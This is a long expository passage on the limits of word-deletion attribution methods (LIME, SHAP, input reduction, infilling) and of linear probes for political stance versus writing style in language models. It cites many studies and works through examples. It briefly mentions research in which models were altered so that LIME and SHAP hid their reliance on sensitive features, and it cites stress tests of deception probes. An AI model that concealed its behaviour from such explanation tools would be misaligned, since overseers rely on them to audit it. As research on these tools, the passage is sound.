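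Displaying only the top-scoring words can make an explanation more misleading. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) points out that LIME and SHAP explain one label at a time and give low scores to words that count against it, so such a display omits those words. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain". The full note implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital, but without "denies" the chance appears to be 80%. In a political text, the omitted word could be the "not" that reverses a claim.

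### Reducing a question to one word

Another way to test word scores is to delete the words that score lowest. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, called this *input reduction*. They repeatedly removed the least important word and stopped just before the model's prediction changed. If the importance scores are right, the remaining words should be the ones that justify the prediction.

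The researchers tried this on three tasks. One model answered questions about a passage, another judged whether a second sentence followed from the first, and a third answered questions about images. They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the passage, first sentence or image alone. To save time, they estimated each word's importance from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. They also searched several deletion paths at once to find the shortest remaining text.

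On average, 2.27 words remained in the questions about passages, 1.50 in the sentences and 2.30 in the questions about images. The models' confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the word "did". The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

On 200 examples per task, human scores on the passage questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 after input reduction, and human accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. When people were shown two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one with words removed at random, they chose each almost equally often.

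Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewarded the models for confident answers to sensible questions but never for low confidence on nonsense. Overfitting late in training was not the whole cause, because one of the models behaved similarly at earlier stages. One example is the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage named both teams' practice grounds, and "Broncos" was the first word deleted, but the model still gave the Broncos' ground with about 0.9 confidence. This resembles a stance classifier that gives the same verdict after the target is deleted.

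The word scores were also unstable. Removing one minor word from a question about a company that won a free advertisement changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Tang and colleagues later used LIME and two Shapley methods to look for the source of such instability. Noise in a classifier's input word vectors changed the ranking of the words, but noise in its output probabilities barely did. They concluded that the instability probably came more from the classifiers than from the explanation methods.

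Feng and colleagues then trained their models further, rewarding correct answers on ordinary inputs and uncertainty on the reduced ones:

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

Here y is the correct answer to x, x̃ is a reduced input, H is the entropy of the model's predictions (higher when they are more evenly spread), and λ sets the balance. After this training, reduction left 4.97, 2.20 and 2.87 words, and people's score on the reduced passage questions rose from 32 to 52. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, so two models can perform equally well on normal text but give different explanations because they treat fragments differently.

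### Text unlike the training data

Fragments such as "The tax cut did" rarely occur in the tweets, articles or answers used to train stance classifiers. Researchers call such inputs *out-of-distribution*. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Suppose a model learns to classify single words, and a researcher explains its verdicts by replacing each word with a blank marker. The model never saw the marker in training, so its score for the marker depends largely on its random starting values and other training settings. Each explanation compares the word's score with the marker's, so the explanation also depends on those values and settings, though readers will assume it reflects what the model learned from data.

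Deleting a word can also leave a grammatical sentence that takes the opposite position, as when "The tax cut did not fail" becomes "The tax cut did fail." The 0.7 that leave-one-out gives to "not" is therefore the difference between the classifier's scores for two contrary claims. Replacing "not" with a blank marker would show that a word is missing, so the comparison would be between the original claim and an incomplete sentence.

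Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from two collections, one of film reviews and one of sentence pairs. They removed the same randomly chosen words with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from how the words were removed. Replacing words with a special mask token did well, as did keeping the network from attending to them. Deleting the words was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method in one set of tests, and replacing their vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse in another.

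The damage depends on how much text is deleted. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Double Trouble*, using BERT-based classifiers on three tasks. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, while LIME's copies, which lack about half the words, lowered it by 16.4 to 25.7 points. Some of that larger loss is expected because half the evidence is missing. Still, LIME relies far more than leave-one-out does on the classifier's predictions for badly broken text.

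Lin and colleagues show theoretically that two models can give the same output for every realistic input and still receive different explanations, if the removal method produces unrealistic inputs for which the models give different outputs. They cite earlier work in which researchers altered models so that LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the models' reliance on sensitive features.

### Register has no word to delete

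Deleting words is a good way to test whether a phrase like "death tax" changed a stance verdict. It works less well for register, which is spread over a whole text. A formal answer may have long sentences, few contractions, an impersonal tone and Latinate vocabulary, so it still sounds formal after one formal word is deleted.

Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 to an answer's score if it contains at least one of ten formal expressions, and an answer contains all ten. Leave-one-out gives each expression a score of 0, because the other nine are still there when it is deleted. Shapley values divide the 0.3 equally, giving each expression 0.03, which is easy to overlook beside a partisan phrase with a score of 0.2. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that leave-one-out has this weakness in general, because removing one word can make another more important to the model.

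Some features of register don't belong to any single word. The style classifier of Potthast and colleagues, for example, used readability scores and the number of paragraphs. A lack of slang is also a sign of formality, but deleting words can't test the effect of words that are absent. Deletion can also change the register, because a formal sentence without its articles and auxiliary verbs reads like a telegram. If the score then falls, the cause may be the lost meaning or the telegraphic style. Rewriting the whole answer in another register avoids this difficulty but may change its claims.

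### Planting a known shortcut

Explanations of a classifier's verdicts are usually hard to check, because nobody knows which words the classifier used. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by inserting artificial words into film reviews and online comments and setting the labels according to those words. They trained classifiers on a mixture of these examples and ordinary ones, then tested whether attribution methods ranked the inserted words highest.

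The planted words formed three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one word determined the label. In the second, a word counted only if another word was also present. In the third, two words always appeared and their order determined the label. The trained classifiers were correct on at least 99.7% of test texts with planted words, while classifiers that had never seen the shortcuts were correct on 50%, which is good evidence that the planted words drove the verdicts.

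Besides LIME, the researchers tested methods that use gradients and need no deletion. The simplest scores each word by the size of its gradient. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline to the real text. The figures below are for BERT and show the share of planted words that the method ranked at the top, as a range over the three collections.

| Method | One word | Word that needs another | Order of two words |
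|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |

LIME found almost every single-word shortcut but missed many planted words when the label depended on a pair of words. A negated claim also depends on a pair, so LIME may find words like "pro-life" but miss those in "did not fail". On average, LIME also did worse when it erased words than when it masked them, which fits the results of Hase and colleagues.

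The gradient's size did best for BERT but is not a general solution. With an LSTM, an older type of network, it found only about half the planted words in the two-word shortcuts. For BERT, averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring its overall size lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. The size also has no sign, so it can show that "death tax" was important but not whether the phrase pushed the verdict left or right.

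Later work gives further reasons for caution about gradients. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients, when applied to hate-speech detection, often picked out a few toxic keywords and missed words that mattered because of their context. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradients can mislead because they measure sensitivity to very small changes, while people want to know what would happen after a larger one. It also criticizes deletion methods for their out-of-distribution baselines.

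Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used more natural shortcuts. They put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's (the "bad" actor) into negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. When these names appeared in just 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor with the "bad" one cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. They then compared the scores that attribution methods gave to the "bad" name and to random names. The two sets of scores overlapped about as little under LIME as under a new method that follows the model's attention to each word, and they overlapped more under integrated gradients. The new method beat LIME on a second measure, which compares the gap between the average scores with their spread. A wide gap makes it easier to choose a cut-off when nobody knows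 the shortcut in advance.

The new method needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME, but it could overstate the role of style. A model that processes a sentence correctly may gather information from the whole sentence at its last token, and the method could then attribute the verdict to a full stop.

In both experiments, the shortcut was a word or a short sequence of words. An equivalent test for register would make one side's texts formal and the other's casual, so it would have no short list of planted words to check an explanation against.

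### Deletion against a matched pair

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) compared SHAP with activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations from a run on one text into a run on another. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model judged whether statements defied common sense. The researchers swapped a few words in each illogical statement to make it logical. They kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, so the swapped words must have caused the change in its answer.

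SHAP gave the swapped words a higher average score than the rest in only 12% of cases with the logical version. The paper also gives a figure of 50% for SHAP, which seems to cover cases where the swapped words also ranked higher in the original version, but the wording is ambiguous. For patching, the share was nearly 95% across both versions.

However, the comparison favours patching, because its two runs differ only in the swapped words, which indicates where to look. SHAP is given one statement at a time and compares it with versions that lack various words. Yeo and colleagues also concede that the words whose replacement changes an answer need not be the most important words in the text. The 12% is therefore a poor estimate of how often SHAP is wrong, but it shows that an explanation based on deletion can disagree with a controlled change to the same sentence.

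### Tests on text that models generate

To find out why a chatbot wrote a left-leaning answer, researchers delete parts of the prompt and see how the answer changes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deleted whole sentences, using 500 examples from two collections, for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. It started with the sentences that had the highest attribution scores and measured how quickly the original response became less probable. A new method that organises the scores in a graph outperformed a simpler version in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

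The probability of the original response measures exact wording. It falls whether the model would now take the opposite side or the same side in different words. These outcomes should count differently in an audit of political answers.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a measure that is closer to position. It has the model write a new text from the selected parts of the prompt alone, and another from the prompt without those parts. A second model then judges whether each new text entails or contradicts a chosen sentence from the original output. The selected parts explain the sentence well if

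Gap = F(text from the selected parts) − F(text from the rest)

is large, where F is the probability of entailment. The judging model can normally also answer "neutral", but the researchers removed that option. "A rise may help workers" does not strictly entail "A rise helps workers", but with only two options the judge would probably choose entailment. That makes the measure fairly insensitive to hedging, which is useful for tracking position and a drawback for studying style.

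Removing the important parts had a limited effect for every method the paper tested, because the model could write plausible text from memory. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller had the same problem when they ranked the passages of a prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, adds that unnatural prompts can trigger unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. In a political audit, a refusal after a deletion could be mistaken for a change of stance.

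Some tests of attribution methods avoid all-or-nothing deletion by keeping each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher scores overall then keeps more of the text, which can make the method look better. It proposes adjusting the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

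### Filling the gap with plausible words

One repair replaces a deleted word with plausible alternatives. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) has BERT suggest words for the gap and averages the classifier's scores over them:

p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(y | w, x₋ᵢ) · p(w | x₋ᵢ),

where y is the verdict and w ranges over the possible words. A likely word therefore counts for more than an unlikely one.

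The flaw is that the original word is often the most likely replacement. Suppose BERT fills the gap in "The tax cut did ___ fail" with "not" 90% of the time and "indeed" 10% of the time, and the classifier's support scores for the two versions are 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.73, so "not" gets an importance of 0.07 instead of 0.7, the difference between the two scores. The published method compares log-odds rather than probabilities, but the effect is similar.

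Pham and colleagues found this problem in practice. BERT guessed the missing word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the task. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", those three words got scores near zero, even after the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer, which should have altered the explanation.

They also explained why the method had looked better in earlier tests. A test favours explanation methods that alter the text the same way it does, whether by erasing words or by filling the gaps with BERT. With measures that avoid this circularity, they found no evidence that infilling improves on leave-one-out.

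Infilling was somewhat more useful for LIME, which deletes many words at once. When the researchers removed the words that LIME ranked highest and trained new classifiers on the remaining text, accuracy fell slightly further if LIME had used infilling. Infilling did not make the explanations agree better with the words that people had marked as important, but such agreement is weak evidence because a classifier may have used words that a person would not mark.

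### Training the classifier on masked text

Researchers can train the classifier on the altered text instead of making that text more natural. Hase and colleagues added a heavily masked copy of each training text, with the same label. This raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary test sets by 0.7 points, averaged over six collections. It also removed most of the differences between ways of deleting words.

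After this training, explanations often scored worse on the usual tests. On a set of yes-or-no questions, for instance, removing the words LIME picked lowered the classifier's confidence by 52 points before the training and 36 after. Hase and colleagues argue that the higher figure was misleading because an ordinary classifier is easier to push to an extreme verdict with text it has never learned to handle.

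Hase and colleagues kept the original label on randomly masked texts, so their models learned how much the remaining words reveal about it. Feng and colleagues instead trained their model to be uncertain about fragments that had been misleading it. Either approach can be reasonable, but the choice affects which words later appear important.

Both also require access to the classifier's training, which an auditor who can only send texts to a commercial detector doesn't have. Jethani and colleagues train a separate model on randomly masked inputs and use it to evaluate explanations. Hase and colleagues object that such a stand-in may not reflect how the original model reached its verdict.

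### Scoring phrases and pairs

A researcher can also treat "not fail" as one unit. Deleting it lowers the tax sentence's score from 0.8 to 0.5, so the phrase gets 0.3 and neither word gets a separate score. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes methods that alter such spans of text. Pham and colleagues suggest that infilling may work better for phrases than for single words, because losing several adjacent words affects a classifier more, but they did not test this.

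Phrase scores still depend on someone choosing the right phrases. A negation can be far from the claim it reverses, as in "I do not accept the argument that the tax cut failed". A hedge in an opening sentence can weaken everything after it.

Interaction scores don't require that choice. A program can compute the score that was 0.8 in the tax example for any two words, wherever they are in the text. But a 200-word answer has 19,900 pairs, and some constructions, such as a double negative with a hedge, involve three words. Each score also relies on texts with two words deleted, which are more likely to be unnatural. Bastings and colleagues left methods designed for interactions out of their planted-shortcut tests but suggested them for future tests.

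## Probes that separate political topics, and any other topics

A probe uses a model's activations on an intact text, so it doesn't rely on fragments like "The tax cut did". But activations hold so much information about a text that a classifier can predict almost any label from them, including labels unrelated to politics.

### How a linear probe learns

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 answers about the minimum wage and has labelled each one +1 for support or −1 for opposition. The model reads an answer, and the researcher saves the activation h at one layer, often at the last token, when the model has processed the whole text. A linear probe gives each number in h a weight and adds up the results:

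score = w · h + b.

A positive score counts as support and a negative one as opposition. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the model as it was. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, a study of how models represent requests to AI assistants, chose the weights that minimised

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the label of example i. The first term is large when scores have the wrong sign, and the second discourages large weights. Researchers usually repeat this at many layers, and they treat w as a direction in activation space along which the label varies.

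A probe's high accuracy on new texts does not show that the model's answers depend on the label. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether 1,200 proposed conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. A linear probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a random valid item scores higher than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Much of this information was also present in the model's scores for "yes" and "no", but the score for "yes" was always higher.

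Accuracy also doesn't show which property the probe detects. A probe trained on stance labels may respond to formality if the formal texts in its training set mostly take one side.

### Forty-eight prompts in 4,096 dimensions

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, collected 24 prompts on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and paired each with a control prompt on another subject. Probes then learned to tell the two groups apart in nine open models, with weights from the ridge formula

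w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the 48 rows of X are the activations, y holds the labels and λ again restrains the weights. At every layer tested, the probes classified all 48 prompts correctly.

The same method distinguished food from technology, science from history, and geography from music just as well. Frank ran these "null probes" on only two models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, with only 16 prompts per pair of topics, but there is a mathematical reason to expect the same result in the other models.

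An activation in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,096 weights to satisfy 48 equations of the form w · hᵢ = yᵢ. Unless one of the activations is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for each of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible sets of labels. Similarly, a straight line on a sheet of paper can divide three points into any two groups as long as the points do not lie in a row, but with four points, some groupings are impossible. In 4,096 dimensions, some groupings become impossible only when there are more than 4,097 points.

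The ridge penalty rules out an exact fit but makes little difference. The fitted scores equal K(K + λI)⁻¹y, where K = XXᵀ contains the dot products between prompts. They stay close to y as long as λ, which Frank set to 1, is small compared with K.

Frank confirmed the point by shuffling the labels at random 200 times. In Qwen3-8B, from layer 3 onward, probes trained on the shuffled labels still scored 100% on their training prompts. Frank also used cross-validation, training probes on part of the collection, testing them on the rest, and rotating the parts six times. Accuracy on the held-out prompts was about 50% with shuffled labels and, across eight models, between 73% and 100% with the true labels. The activations therefore contain information about the true labels that carries over to new prompts.

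In a harder version of this test, probes trained on five sensitive topics classified prompts about the sixth with an average accuracy of 93.8% to 100%, depending on the model. These figures are for each model's best layer, which Frank chose after seeing the results. Averaging over a fixed band of middle and later layers instead lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4 and from 99.0% to 83.3% for Phi-4, but changed it little for most of the other models. Most topics had fewer than ten prompts.

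Success on a new topic shows that the probe has learned more than the vocabulary of Tiananmen, but it may have learned to detect Chinese politics rather than sensitivity. Style can cause a similar problem. If the opponents of every policy in a collection write casually, a probe that detects casual writing will do well on each new policy without detecting stance.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed on new text by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily probes do this. Their real task was to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real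 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe trained on activations from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A more complex probe, with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy on the real task is slightly higher, but its low selectivity makes that accuracy weaker evidence about ELMo.

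*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks with a fixed label for each word do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but its label in the control never changes, so the ideal solver only memorises labels. Selectivity is also limited as a test of stance probes, because a probe that reads only formality could have high selectivity. Formality is a general property of texts, and a probe can learn to recognise it without memorising words.

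A control can instead target the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activation patching would succeed with activations from different points in a model's written reasoning. Patching succeeded more often with activations from earlier points, so a probe might have relied only on position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 for the Llama model and 0.26 for the Qwen model.

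A stance study could test whether a probe relies on style by shuffling the stance labels within each style. Suppose 80% of the formal texts support a policy and 80% of the casual ones oppose it. Shuffling labels separately among the formal texts and the casual texts preserves both percentages. A probe that uses only formality will therefore score about 80% on both the real and the shuffled labels, while a probe that detects stance will score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

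### What the visible text gives away

Another check is to train a classifier on simple features of the visible text and compare it with the probe. Villuri and colleagues did this in a second experiment, in which the models wrote the conclusions themselves and probes predicted which ones were correct. A classifier using ten features of the written answer, including measures of its length, format and completeness, did at least as well as the probes. With labels based on keywords, the classifier had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With stricter labels from two LLM judges, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Incorrect answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, so the classifier could identify them by their form.

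*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared each probe with the strongest of four classifiers that had no access to the activations and instead used features of the question, such as its words, subject area and expected difficulty. The probe's lead was at most about 3 percentage points in predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, which was no more than the variation between test runs. Its lead was larger in predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer, at 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B.

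Researchers can also add the activations to a baseline and measure the improvement. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them raised the AUC by 0.0016 to 0.0596 over a baseline that used information from the model's output. The smallest gain came where the baseline was already close to perfect.

A suitable baseline for a stance probe would use sentence length, readability, hedges and similar features. If the baseline were as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that it detects positions, but the match would not prove that it detects style either.

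### Items with misleading cues

Test items whose wording suggests the wrong label are more informative. Choo and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, as a booking does. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need to check live inventory, but the text already includes the requested number.

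The table shows how often each method got all three labels right. The probes were trained on activations from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other methods used only the text.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Short sequences of words and characters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

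The probes' lead over the best text-only method grew from 6–9 points to 20–24. Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the result for the ten visible features. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, the form of an answer largely revealed whether it was correct, whereas Choo and colleagues worded their requests to mislead. Villuri and colleagues' yes-or-no task supports this explanation. The probe reached an AUC of 0.96 on that task, against 0.76 for a baseline that measured how many words the conclusion shared with the premises. It still reached 0.90 on invalid conclusions that used essentially the same words as the valid ones.

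In political collections, surface features often predict the label. For example, individual words were almost enough to sort the Kavanaugh tweets by stance. A probe's high score on such tweets would therefore be little evidence that it had detected stance rather than wording. To separate the two, a researcher would need test items such as angry, casual texts in favour of a policy whose supporters usually write formally.

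Even so, the probes in the table lost about a third of their accuracy on the misleading requests. Some of that loss probably occurred because the probes relied on surface cues, though the requests may also have been harder in other ways. GPT-5 wrote the requests and Claude Sonnet 5 screened them, so their wording may be similar. The probes may have outperformed sentence embeddings only because larger models represent text better. Choo and colleagues also did not test whether the models use the information the probes detect when choosing tools.

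A misleading test item can also contain the cues without the property. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, tested deception probes this way and found that they often reacted to harmless sarcasm and recitation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual relation between truth and three properties that often accompany it. All eight earlier probes it examined failed at least one of the three tests.

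### When style and stance go together in training

Suppose every supporter in the training set writes formally and every opponent casually. The stance labels and the style labels are then identical, so training a "stance probe" and training a "style probe" are the same calculation and produce the same weights. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this *perfect aliasing*. If the researcher then tests the probe only on casual supporters and formal opponents, each style label is the opposite of the stance label, and

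AUC for style = 1 − AUC for stance.

If a probe's scores identify style with an AUC of 0.9, an AUC of 0.1 for stance from the same scores does not show that the model no longer represents stance. Training the probe on texts where the stance and style labels differ addresses this problem. Partisan directions that researchers derive from congressional tweets may have the same problem, since the parties may differ in register as well as in position.

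Cross-validation cannot detect the problem, because the held-out texts follow the same pattern. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, and took the examples of each kind from a different dataset. Cross-validated accuracy was 100%. It fell to chance after the researchers subtracted everything that a linear formula could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They concluded that the probes had detected format. But the dataset and the kind of reasoning coincided exactly, so subtracting one also removed the other. Accuracy would have fallen whether the probes had detected format or reasoning, so this design cannot distinguish the two.

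Partial overlap can also make a probe unreliable. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can rely on a second property even when the intended one is enough for perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes that maximise the *margin*, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example.

An invented example with two numbers per text, one for stance and one for formality, shows how this works. Two supporters are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two opponents are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The stance number alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting stance and formality equally also does this, with a larger margin of √2, or about 1.41, so a probe trained to maximize the margin will use equal weights. Formality increases the margin because it agrees with stance in the two texts nearest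 the stance-only boundary, even though it disagrees in the other two. The trained probe will then classify a mildly supportive but very casual text at (1, −2) as opposed.

### Removing a concept from the activations

If style confuses a stance probe, one possible remedy is to remove style from the activations first. An early method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe for the unwanted concept and deletes the activation's component along the probe's direction:

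h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. The researcher then trains a new probe and repeats the step until no linear probe can predict the concept.

Removing a probe's direction works only if that direction is correct. If a formality probe gives equal weight to stance and formality, removing its direction moves a text at (1, 1) to (0, 0), which erases its stance as well. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted concept, so a successful removal should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removal reduced this classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

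Researchers often test whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept and checking whether performance drops. These failures also undermine that test, because performance dropped even though the classifiers had not relied on the concept.

Later methods find the projection P directly, by requiring the new activations Ph to have zero covariance with the concept z. No linear probe can then predict z. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition that protects a wanted label y:

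Cov(Ph, z) = 0 and Cov(Ph, y) = Cov(h, y).

They also proved that this protection makes no difference if the researcher then trains a new linear classifier without a penalty on its weights, because two methods that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions. The protection matters when the classifier stays fixed or when training includes a penalty. It can't help with perfect aliasing, because z and y are then the same label, and its covariance with the activations cannot be both zero and unchanged.

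Removing an unwanted property works better when it varies independently of the content. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed information about a document's language from text embeddings. This improved searches for matching summaries of Swiss court cases in every comparison but one, where the search was already perfect. Those summaries came in matched pairs in different languages, but political texts rarely come in matched formal and casual versions.

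Linear removal also leaves traces that a more complex probe can find, as the four-layer probe did with partisan word vectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes removing such traces as largely an open problem. Avitan and Goldberg (2026), in *MANCE*, have since improved on earlier nonlinear methods in tests across 119 settings by restricting each change to the region where activations from natural text lie. They still identify correlated concepts as the main difficulty, because removing one can damage the others.

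Kumar and colleagues propose a check that requires no removal. It looks at the texts that break the usual pattern, such as those by casual supporters and formal opponents, and compares the probe's accuracy on them, A, with the accuracy A\* of a probe trained on texts of a single style:

spuriousness = |1 − A / A\*|.

If the stance probe is right on 60% of these texts and a probe that could not have learned the link with style is right on 80%, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 would mean that the two probes do equally well. Collections with strong correlations contain few such texts. Kumar and colleagues suggest creating more by rewriting existing ones, but the result then depends on whether the rewrites are varied enough and preserve the rest of the meaning.

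## A partisan direction in Llama 3.1 that also tracks formal writing

Like the partisan word vectors, a probe trained on party labels can pick up style and subject matter as well as position. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes to tell Republicans from Democrats in 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress. She used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model.

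### One direction from 190,491 tweets

Each tweet's label was its author's party. Tam recorded the model's activation at the last token of every tweet and trained a logistic probe at each of the 32 layers. The cross-validated AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and changed little after that. She chose layer 18 for her later experiments, where the direction was stable and enough layers remained for a change to affect the output. The AUC there was 0.945, or 0.935 with cross-validation, and the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart.

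The probe had about 46 tweets for each of its 4,096 weights, so it could not fit arbitrary labels, which a probe trained on only 48 prompts can do. But unless all of a member's tweets were in the same test fold, it could have learned the habits of individual members, such as a favourite hashtag. Potthast and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their style classifier on publishers absent from the training data.

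A simpler direction, from the average Democratic activation to the average Republican one, reached an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but a single dimension could also produce it. Suppose the parties' texts are equally formal on average and each activation consists of two numbers. The first is party (+1 for Republican, −1 for Democratic) plus the text's formality, and the second is formality alone. The difference between the averages points along the first number, so its scores mix party with formality. A probe does better by subtracting the second number from the first, which leaves only party.

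Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), to the activations raises party by 2 and lowers formality by 1, although the parties in the example do not differ in formality. Adding the difference between the averages, (1, 0), changes only party. A probe's direction is therefore good for reading a property, but adding it to change that property can also change others.

### Changes of position and changes of register

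Adding a direction while a model writes is called *steering*. Tam replaced the activation h at layer 18 with

h′ = h + αω̂,

where ω̂ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards the Republican side and a negative one towards the Democratic side. She tried this on 150 prompts about contested issues, most of them unfinished sentences, with pushes between 15% and 30% of the activation's length.

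Some completions changed position. For "Medicare for All would", the leftward push produced a promise of insurance for every American that was "more equitable and effective", while the rightward push produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". Others changed mainly in register. Both completions of "Repealing Obamacare would" opposed repeal. The leftward one quoted Harry Reid, a former Democratic leader of the Senate, calling it "reckless", and the rightward one cited the American Cancer Society and two other medical organisations.

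In the second example, the model also failed to change position, since it still opposed repeal when steered right. In another case, its positions were the opposite of what the steering should have produced. The model called packing the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy when it was steered left. When steered right, it first called the idea a power grab by Trump, but then pointed out that the Constitution sets no number of justices and that a law setting the number at 13 would be constitutional.

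Tam found a third pattern, in which the model invented quotations from real people or organisations on the matching side. These quotations don't fit neatly under style or stance. Citing the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, signals a leaning to readers even if the claim it supports is neutral, and could also change a detector's score when the text's position stays the same.

Tam gives examples rather than counts and had no independent raters judge the texts, so it is unclear how often each pattern occurred. A comparison with random directions of the same strength would also have helped, because some changes in wording may come from disturbing the model at all. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) found that strong random pushes cut the variety of words in one small model's output by about a third. Random disturbance doesn't explain the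 Medicare pair well, though, because opposite pushes produced opposite positions, each on the expected side.

Tam also removed the partisan component, but this did not reliably make the text neutral. A completion about Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, while the Medicare completion became "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy".

### A Republican score for neutral answers

In a second study, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the same model 84 prompts on policy, history, science and everyday matters, such as the best way to cook a steak. She judged all the answers neutral. On abortion, for example, the model called access "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments on both sides.

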